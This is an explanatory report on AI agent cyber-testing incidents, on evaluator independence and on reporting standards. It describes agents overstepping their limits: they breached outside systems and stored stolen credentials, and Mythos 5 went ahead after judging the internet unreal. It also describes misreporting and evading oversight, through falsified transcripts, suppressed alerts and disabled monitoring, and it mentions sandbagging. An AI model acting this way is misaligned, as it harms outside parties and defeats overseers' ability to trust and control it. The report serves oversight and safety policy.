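Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. At first it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it blamed both, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. It had also resumed testing with more controls, including real-time detection. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misbehaviour this serious. It has added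 a deliberately misconfigured exercise to see what a model does when cheating is the only way to succeed.

Irregular was also running the test when a Meta model gained internet access and hacked another company. SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports Meta's explanation, again a "misconfiguration". Google also had a case involving Irregular. A developer that hires an evaluator still has to do its own check of the test environment, because one evaluator's mistake can give several developers' models internet access.

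The UK's AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave Mythos 5 live internet access for a cyber test and ran it without its cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. eSecurity Planet reports that the model did not escape its sandbox and that AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The network worked as AISI intended, so the failed assumption was about the model's behaviour on it. Anthropic began a detailed analysis of this case along with three of its own.

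### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its conduct is a public nuisance, the legal term for a harm to a whole community. According to the complaint, as Xinhua reports it, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed attacks. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding details, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes this accusation at length.

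OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and points to the reports it has published, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested these claims yet.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could cost it far more. California also argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. An ordinary penetration test seldom raises the question of harm to outsiders, because the owner who agreed to the test bears most of the risk.

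### What an agent test needs

An agreement for testing an AI agent should contain everything in an ordinary testing agreement, plus terms that protect outsiders. Each term should also be checked before the test begins, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had barriers on paper.

| Term | What the agreement requires | Check before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Verified isolation | The agent can reach only listed systems, even if one barrier fails | Someone who did not build the environment tries every route out, including shared services |
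| Live monitoring | Staff or software watch network traffic and the agent's actions throughout | Testers stage a harmless breach and see whether the alert arrives |
| A tested stop | A severe alert pauses every run, and only a named person can approve a restart | Staff halt a full-size practice run and time it |
| Notice to outsiders | Anyone affected hears within a fixed time, with enough detail to secure their systems | Staff prepare the message and the contacts, and send a trial notice to each other |
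| Assigned liability | One party compensates outsiders first and settles with the other afterwards | Both parties confirm that their insurance covers what an agent does |

Practice runs without a break-in can't show that a test is isolated. Anthropic found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 runs it reviewed. If every run had carried that risk, 1,000 practice runs would have had a 96% chance of showing no break-in, even with an open connection. Testing for a connection directly is quicker and more reliable. Test builders can also give fictional companies web addresses ending in ".example", which nobody can register, so that a search for the target doesn't lead to a real business.

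Monitoring can't rely only on the agent's own record of what it did. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The monitor also has to run where the agent can't reach it. California's complaint cites an October report from OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

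OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a clear improvement on leaving the decision to whoever is on call, but it may be too slow for a large group of agents. Seven hundred agents can do 350 hours of work in half an hour. A better default is to pause first and investigate afterwards, although this wastes some computing time on false alarms. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a run if nobody answers the page. CalMatters reports that a panel advising California's governor wants developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut those systems down in an emergency.

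Stopping the agents doesn't undo what they have done. Mythos 5's package stayed online for about an hour, until the registry's security systems removed it, and OpenAI's agents had stored stolen credentials in an account on an outside service. A stop procedure should therefore include revoking credentials, removing anything the agents left on other people's systems and saving the evidence. Someone who has seen all the earlier warnings should approve any restart. OpenAI restarted its tests in July before the leaders handling the incident understood the message board.

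It is useful to notify the companies whose services a test relies on before it starts, although a warning isn't consent. Testers can't warn the whole internet, so for everyone else, notice after an incident matters most. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and was still trying to reach one of them three days later. A contract could reasonably require a first attempt at notification within 24 hours of identifying an incident.

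A contract can divide the cost of an accident between the developer and the evaluator, but it can't take away an outsider's right to sue. It makes sense for the developer to pay first, because it chose to run the model without safeguards and is usually easier for an outsider to identify than the evaluator. If the evaluator left a connection open, the developer can then recover the money from the evaluator.

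### Realism against containment

Isolation makes a test less realistic. Real attackers have the internet, and an agent without it may fail because it can't install a program or look up a manual, in which case the test would understate its ability. An artificial network can also change how the agent behaves. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 identified its plan as unacceptable if the internet was real, then went ahead after concluding that it wasn't. A test inside an obvious simulation might therefore show misconduct that would not happen elsewhere, or miss misconduct that would happen elsewhere. AISI could observe what the model did on the live internet only because AISI had provided a connection.

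But the testers gain the information while strangers bear part of the risk. The risk is also hardest to judge when developers most want to test, because they evaluate a new model before they know what it can do, often with its safeguards off. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the information against the risk.

Testers can get much of the realism without involving strangers. Organisations could offer their live systems for agent tests, as banks do for human testers under the UK's CBEST scheme. A sandbox can hold its own copies of software packages and a stored section of the web, so the agent has its tools and manuals without a live connection. This adds work, and stored pages go out of date, but it should be enough for most tests of hacking ability. OpenAI now bars its high-risk workloads from the live internet and allows them, at most, a cached service for specific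 tasks.

Testers can also leave more safeguards on. OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. To measure hacking ability, testers have to switch off the refusals that would stop the model from attacking its assigned target, but they don't have to remove every instruction that tells it to leave other systems alone. They should first check that these instructions don't lower the score on legitimate tasks.

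Live access is hardest to replace when testers want to know what an agent will do on the open internet without being asked. They should start with a closed copy, then allow connections to a short list of consenting sites, and go further only if the earlier results aren't enough to make the decision the test is meant to inform. An agent that attacks systems outside its scope in the closed copy should not get a live connection with its safeguards off.

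## Who does the assessing: access, pay and independence

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach but let the tests continue, and outsiders had no way to question that decision at the time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated afterwards. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they rated the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. The people who know most about a model usually work for its developer, and nearly everyone else has to ask the developer for access.

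### Four kinds of assessor

| Assessor | What they can usually see | What they can publish | Whom they depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Training records, unreleased versions, logs, colleagues' doubts | What the company approves | The developer, for pay and often for shares |
| Outside organisation that the developer invites | Whatever the contract allows | From nearly everything to nothing without approval | The developer, for access and sometimes for fees |
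| Uninvited researcher | The public product, or the full parameters of an open-weight model | Anything lawful | Their own funders, and the developer's willingness to leave their accounts open |
| Government institute | What developers agree to share, plus the government's own secrets | What the government and its terms with the developer allow | The government, for money and priorities; developers, for cooperation |

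The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, concludes that outside assessments can complement internal work but not replace it. That conclusion suits its members, but it is probably right, because outside assessors won't learn in a few weeks what the people who built a system know. Internal teams, however, can end up confirming what they already believe, and OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* cites protection against this "self-confirmation" as a reason to bring in outsiders.

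According to the Forum, outsiders may check the developer's tests, run different tests, or supply skills and staff that the developer lacks. Someone who only fills a staffing gap is in effect a temporary member of the internal team, and the developer shouldn't present that work as an independent check.

Government institutes don't need the developer's money and may know things about weapons that a company can't legally learn, but they still tend to need the developer's cooperation. In a July 2025 reply to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside assessors early versions and final candidates of its o3 model, and named the US and UK institutes among those it worked with. A government can also change what its institute looks for. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent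 Supreme Court decisions have left US federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence.

The main advantage of uninvited research is that the developer can't approve the findings in advance. But uninvited researchers get the poorest access to closed models, and they risk losing it or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. They may also struggle to get attention for their findings. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance complained in ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* (March 2024) that people find problems, but only public "gotcha" moments have any impact.

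### What each level of access can support

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | That a user can get a particular harmful answer | Whether a refusal hides an ability, and which safeguard caused it |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing makes it refuse and, beside the ordinary version, how much the safeguards prevent | Whether the model is holding back |
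| Reasoning traces and full transcripts | Whether the model visibly cheated, or wrote that it was in a test | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Weights, or permission to train the model further | Whether more training brings out more ability, and what the model's internal activity reveals | How the developer trained it, and what its own tests found |
| Internal documents, logs and staff | Whether the developer trained on the test questions, left out bad results or ignored a warning | What nobody at the company noticed or recorded |

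*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites earlier research which found that many rigorous audits need more access than the public interface gives. Testing for hidden ability is one example, because training may undo sandbagging, and assessors can't train a model through a chat window. But the public interface is a good place to test the claim that a stranger can't jailbreak a product, because the stranger will use the same interface.

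More access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it however they like, but can't tell which test results its developer didn't publish. A reviewer with every internal document may still be unable to run the model. Whoever commissions an assessment should therefore choose access that fits the claim being tested, and the report should include only claims that the testers' access could support.

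The model version also matters. The Frontier Model Forum admits that repeating a developer's test requires a near-identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, and that both are often hard to get.

### Time before release

Before OpenAI released Astra, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test what the model could do in biology. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit but then got only four days, as NPR found in the nonprofit's disclosure. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

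Four days may be enough to find a dangerous ability that appears easily. But a failure to find one doesn't carry much weight, because four days is too little time for elicitation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the work was rushed because AI companies "have all the bargaining power".

Developers have a reason to hurry, because rivals gain from every week of delay. But they can give evaluators earlier versions of the model during training, so that evaluators can build and tune their tests on those and use the final week to check the release candidate.

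### Secrets as a reason for limits

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it doesn't publish everything about its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also leak secrets. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture even from evaluators it trusts with most other things, because those evaluators may also work for its competitors.

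These concerns are legitimate, since every copy of a model's weights held outside the company is another that could be stolen. But most of the risk depends on where evaluators work and what they take away. A company can let them study the weights on its own premises and hardware, as Anthropic does with METR's team for its internal systems. Secrecy is a weaker reason to deny evaluators the evidence altogether than to restrict how they access it.

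Secrets are harder to separate from safety findings in the final report. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). For instance, if a model's training method encouraged it to deceive, an evaluator can hardly explain the problem without describing some of the method.

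### How dependence bends a finding

In October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member, has heard much the same from evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts.

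METR takes no payment from AI companies, so the soft pressure on it comes mainly from access. It has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies because it gets to see unreleased models and use their products without paying for all the computing power. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with AI company employees.

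Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI auditing with bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Shopping distorts the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose four evaluators each have a 50% chance, independently, of finding a serious flaw in the time allowed. A developer that hires one gets a clean report half the time. If it hires all four and can choose which report to publish, it has at least one clean report 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴).

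The comparison is imperfect because few organisations can evaluate a leading AI model, which limits how widely a developer can shop around. But a developer can still decide whom to invite back, and Reuters notes that experts have raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters also reported in October that the two companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. If no one has promised to publish an evaluation, the public may never learn that it took place.

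Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that an evaluator may also have a conflict of interest because it relies on repeat contracts from one company, holds its shares, or hopes for a job there. They give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives consistently biased findings in management's favour. Anthropic's evaluator Accenture has a similar double role, since it also promotes business use of Anthropic's products. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

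In AI, the evidence that evaluators' dependence on developers has changed their findings consists mostly of testimony and comparisons with other industries. Nobody has counted the conclusions that evaluators softened. METR and AISI have both published results that embarrassed the developers who gave them access, so dependence doesn't silence every evaluator. But readers can't see what an evaluator left out, and even a critical report might have been harsher if the evaluator had nothing to lose.

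### Disclosure and editorial control

Evaluators have tried to improve their position by agreeing on terms among themselves. The nonprofit Transluce hosted the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* promised a new standard at the event. The standard, AEF-1, sets out minimum operating conditions and a list of questions for evaluators to answer about their access, time and conflicts of interest. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily.

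Because of AEF-1, readers know that SecureBio's Astra test lasted four days instead of 20, and can give a negative result less weight. But the standard couldn't get SecureBio more time, and SecureBio accepted the job on those terms. If every evaluator refused to work for less than 20 days, developers might agree to the longer tests, or they might release models without outside tests.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes stronger measures borrowed from finance and information security: public registers of conflicts, waiting periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on selling other services to an audited client. Such a limit might have forced Accenture to choose between its roles at Anthropic. However, many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it. Koivula and Tlaie add that former employees often can't sell theirs for some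 time, so a strict ban on holding shares would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a non-binding letter calling for standards for independent evaluation. They want AI companies to rely on evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that companies admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. This would greatly reduce soft pressure, because an evaluator who plays down a problem runs the risk that another will report it. However, each extra group takes up employees' time and adds people who could leak a secret.

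### Separating the money and the choice

Other proposals would take decisions away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a federal clearinghouse, which would work as follows:

1. The clearinghouse accredits auditors against minimum standards.
2. Developers that opt in pay fees into a common fund.
3. The clearinghouse assigns an accredited auditor to each audit, and the fund pays for the work.

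Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, which would remove the incentive that vendor-paid laboratories had under the Common Criteria to win business by asking fewer questions. But it would do little for an organisation like METR, which doesn't charge developers. Pooled funding has to come with guaranteed access, or evaluators will still worry about whether a company will let them back in. And if the system is opt-in, the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stay out.

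A clearinghouse would depend on the government instead of the industry. The Federation's own warning about partisan influence applies here, since an administration that dislikes a finding could pressure the people who assign the auditors. Making the clearinghouse independent of any one official would help but wouldn't remove the problem.

In November 2026, a panel advising California's governor recommended that the state license auditors and consider having officials assign them to evaluations. Assignment prevents developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and auditors no longer need to please a developer to get the next job. But an official may assign a cybersecurity firm to judge a biological risk. NPR puts the number of organisations in the field at a few dozen worldwide, so officials may have only one or two to choose from for some tasks.

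Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that when organisations commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, they tend to do the minimum, and assessors find it harder to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. The group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

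He is probably right about cooperation, but a voluntary system offers no remedy when a developer refuses to cooperate. A reasonable compromise is to let developers choose the outsiders who help them improve their models, and to have someone else choose those who verify the developers' public claims.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it during development, instead of giving them a finished model shortly before release. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but accepts that the parallel isn't exact. Unlike bank examiners, who answer to a regulator, the evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

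Anthropic announced its first partner six days later. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic describes an agreement under which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. A team from METR followed in October. OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. The table compares most of these arrangements.

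| Evaluator and host | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
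| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; test its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse what happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

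METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the promise. Its team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings but can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with those redactions. Clubic reports that the team has to keep its work secret even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

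OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and calls the partners credible, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

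The Goodfire agreement is the least like an independent check. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may still make models safer, but it should be classed as help that developers hire for themselves.

Under an unusual rule, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a team ignored an alert. Apollo could report this if it found the alert in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could publish only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumours, but interviews are most useful for learning things nobody wrote down, which would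 often be hard for Apollo to establish independently.

OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Access to staff is of little use to evaluators if staff are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. An agreement for embedded evaluators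 should therefore protect employees who answer the evaluators' questions, and allow private interviews, as METR has proposed.

A small team may not be able to make full use of generous access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. METR's experience with the Hugging Face records supports him. Six people can still investigate a few questions thoroughly if they choose the questions themselves and list what they didn't examine.

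In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) raise the broader concern that embedding will make it normal to evaluate AI on the developer's terms and will concentrate attention on catastrophic risks from a few leading models. Hospitals and employers that use these models rarely get the information they need from developers to evaluate their own systems.

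Embedding is too new for anyone to say whether it works. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* appeared on 13 November, so even a six-week pilot that started that day would run until late December. The things to watch for are whether evaluators publish unfavourable findings that the host didn't already know about, and whether the host invites them back if they do.

### Who is competent to do it

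An evaluator needs to understand both the model and the harm. The Frontier Model Forum asks for technical skill with AI systems, knowledge of the relevant risk and enough statistics to handle the results. Anthropic adds an understanding of how an evaluation can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims during training. The Center for Democracy and Technology considers the whole range of AI harms, so it lists expertise from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety. It also wants audits to cover incentives inside the company. Hardly anyone has all these skills, so an assessment usually needs a team.

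People with the expertise to evaluate AI systems have often worked for AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who previously worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers have "probably" crossed with those of the people they assess. The pool of evaluators is also geographically narrow. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites research in which people from the Global South were consistently underrepresented among evaluators.

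Even experts lack methods for some tasks, and certification cannot supply them. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, admitted that the team had no good approaches for understanding what large groups of AI agents are doing and why.

The main argument against accrediting evaluators soon is that a licence based on a poor standard may give buyers false confidence. Accreditation also takes money and time, which a consulting firm the size of Accenture can easily spare but a university group or a three-person nonprofit might not have. Kalkar and colleagues expect future verifiers to range from established firms to individual consultants, and try to set out minimum obligations that all of them could meet.

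Without accreditation, buyers have to judge evaluators by reputation or price, and a weak evaluator can sell an easy pass. Security testing had the same problem until CREST and similar bodies began to examine testers. The state also can't sensibly assign evaluators to companies without some list of who is qualified.

Accreditation would do more good than harm if it tested skill at a particular job and ignored the size of the organisation. An examiner could give candidates a model with a known ability hidden behind a password, or a product with a planted weakness, and see how much of it they recover in a fixed time. The tasks should be ones that good evaluators can already do. That rules out detecting sandbagging for now, because the blue team in the study by Taylor and colleagues could not do it reliably.

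The licence should cover only the jobs a candidate has passed an exam for, and it should expire after a year or two because methods change. It should be required only for assessments that a law or a regulator relies on. People without a licence should remain free to test a model and publish what they find, so that newcomers could build a reputation before they pay for an exam.

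## What to report and to whom

Even a skilled, independent assessor can write a misleading report. Most readers can't watch the tests or question the testers, so they have to guess how long the testers tried or what they attacked if the report leaves it out.

### What readers need to know

A reader needs eleven facts to judge an adversarial assessment. For each one, the table gives a false conclusion the reader could draw without it.

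| Fact | False conclusion if the report omits it |
|---|---|
| The claim tested | The model is safe in general, when the testers looked only for help with biological weapons |
| The system version, with its settings and safeguards | The result applies to the product on sale, when the testers had an earlier version with stricter filters |
| The testers' access | The model lacks an ability, when it only refused to show it in a public chat window |
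| The attacker assumed | The product resists organised criminals, when the testers imitated a curious amateur |
| The effort spent | The safeguards are strong, when two people tried for an afternoon |
| The number of attempts and the counting rule | One model is safer than another, when its attackers had one try per goal and the other's had hundreds |
| The judge's accuracy | Attacks work 17% of the time, when the true rate is 1% and the judge often flags harmless answers |
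| The failed attempts | An attack is reliable, when it worked once in 200 tries |
| Departures from the plan | The testers predicted their main result, when they picked it from 20 comparisons afterwards |
| Who paid, and other ties to the developer | The assessor had nothing to lose by publishing bad news |
| The developer's right to edit | The published findings are all the findings |

Some of these omissions make a system look safer than it is, and others make it look worse. The last two facts help readers judge how much may be missing from the report, though they don't change any number in it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), also recommends a confidence interval for almost every result.

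If every report has the same list of fields, readers can see which ones are blank. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) points out that medicine already has such reporting guidelines for clinical trials. A checklist offers less protection against deliberate concealment. The paper also cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Someone outside the company has to see the underlying records to catch that kind of concealment.

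### What existing standards require

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its checklist has 28 questions, but at most 23 apply to any one test, because some are only for tests graded by people and others only for tests graded by a model.

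The US standards agency, NIST, is drafting a broader document, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), the draft also stresses fixed budgets, such as 500,000 tokens for an agent, so that a model can't outscore others just by using more computing power.

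| Document | Tests covered | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, version 1 | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Threat model; results that would rule a danger in or out; a sample question; grading method and checks on automated graders; model version and active safeguards; elicitation; uncertainty and number of runs; human baseline; what would disprove the conclusion; disagreements |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks | Objectives; settings such as reasoning effort and temperature |
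| ISED's guidance | Evaluations in general | Purpose and context of use; method; system version and settings; uncertainty and limits; conflicts of interest |
| AEF-1 | Independent evaluations | Access; time; conflicts of interest |

The two most detailed documents don't cover red teaming, and neither does the international network's guidance on elicitation, NAAIMES (2026). NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later, and no version of STREAM for red teaming appears to have come out yet. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers include red teaming in their risk reports after a major jump in a model's abilities, and follow STREAM where it applies.

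Until someone writes a standard for red-teaming, assessors can combine existing standards. STREAM's questions about the model version, safeguards and grading work for most adversarial tests, and AEF-1 covers access and conflicts of interest. Neither STREAM's checklist nor ISED's minimum list includes the hours attackers spent or the developer's right to edit the report. Assessors have to add those, along with the number of attempts allowed per goal and the failed attempts.

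### How three system cards scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to score the spring 2025 model cards (also called system cards or model reports) for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately. All three authors then settled disagreements and gave the developers a chance to object.

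Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at least partly met, and the remaining seven were not met by any. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the reports did combined. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met five of 19. In the o3 report, one test met 11 of 20 and another met eight of 22, so reporting quality varied even within one document.

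Reed and colleagues give three examples of details that would change how a reader interprets a result:

- Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of these comparisons favours Gemini, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.
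- OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had a single correct choice. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, where a model has to find every correct choice. There, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this was more bad luck than concealment.
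- Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan difficult steps.

The scores probably overstate how well the industry reports, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published unusually detailed reports. Those reports also predate STREAM, and no study appears to have scored 2026 system cards in the same way. STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not testing, so a weak test with a complete description would score well.

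The unmet criteria include sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of which results would disprove the developer's conclusion. Developers have some reason to withhold sample questions, which may be dangerous or end up in training data, although Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one with sensitive parts removed. Secrecy is a poor reason to leave out which results would disprove the conclusion. A developer can usually state them in a sentence before the test starts, and without that statement, readers can't tell whether any result would have changed the decision.

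### Rewriting a vague finding

Suppose a system card states that "experts found no serious jailbreak". Readers don't know who the experts were, what they would have counted as serious, or whether they looked for a day or a month. If the testers kept good records, the developer could publish something like this hypothetical finding instead:

> From 7 to 25 September, four testers tried to make version 2.1 of the assistant give working instructions for 40 cyberattacks chosen beforehand. Each tester had at least three years' experience of attacking language models. They spent 300 hours in total, used ordinary accounts with the standard filters switched on, and had a full description of the filters. They made 6,200 attempts, or 155 per cyberattack, by hand and with an attack program. An attempt succeeded if two security specialists agreed that the instructions would work. An automated judge flagged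 90 answers. The specialists read all of these and a random 300 of the other 6,110, and found no successes. The same team had broken version 1.8, which has a known weakness, in 11 hours. The plan allowed 400 hours, but the testers stopped when the developer changed the filters. The developer paid for the work. It could remove only details that would help attackers, and it removed the names of two attack tools.

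This is still short enough for a system card. The result against version 1.8 shows that the team could break a weaker system.

Readers can now also find a weakness in the test. The specialists read 300 of the answers that the judge had not flagged and found nothing harmful. But at 95% confidence, up to about 1% of all the unflagged answers could still be harmful, which would mean about 60 unnoticed successes. The specialists could read more answers or, with less work, check how often the judge flags answers they already know to be harmful.

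The finding doesn't apply to weapons or fraud, or to an attacker who can spend a year trying. It also doesn't cover the new filters, so the developer should repeat at least part of the test before citing the finding for the current product.

### Publishing without helping attackers

Successful attacks are harder to publish, because other people could use the details needed to check them. ISED warns that full publication of jailbreak tests would amount to a step-by-step playbook, and distinguishes three audiences:

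- Developers may need everything, including the prompts that worked, so that they can fix the weakness.
- Trusted bodies, such as government institutes and independent overseers, may receive sensitive details under suitable controls.
- The public should learn how the assessors built and checked the test, and what they found, without anything that reveals the method of attack.

Companies that build products on the model also need a warning. They need to know which products the attack affects and what they can do about it, such as removing the assistant's permission to send email. They rarely need the working prompt.

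Once there are two versions, the public one can become more reassuring than the full one. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer who withholds a detail should give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Assessors could extend this idea to a whole report:

1. They write the full report first and make the public version by cutting it. They mark every cut and give the reason, such as "working prompt" or "trade secret".
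2. An independent reviewer compares the two versions and states publicly whether the summary is fair and the reasons for the cuts are true.
3. The assessors publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone later changes a word, the code will no longer match, so a regulator or court can check that it has the original.

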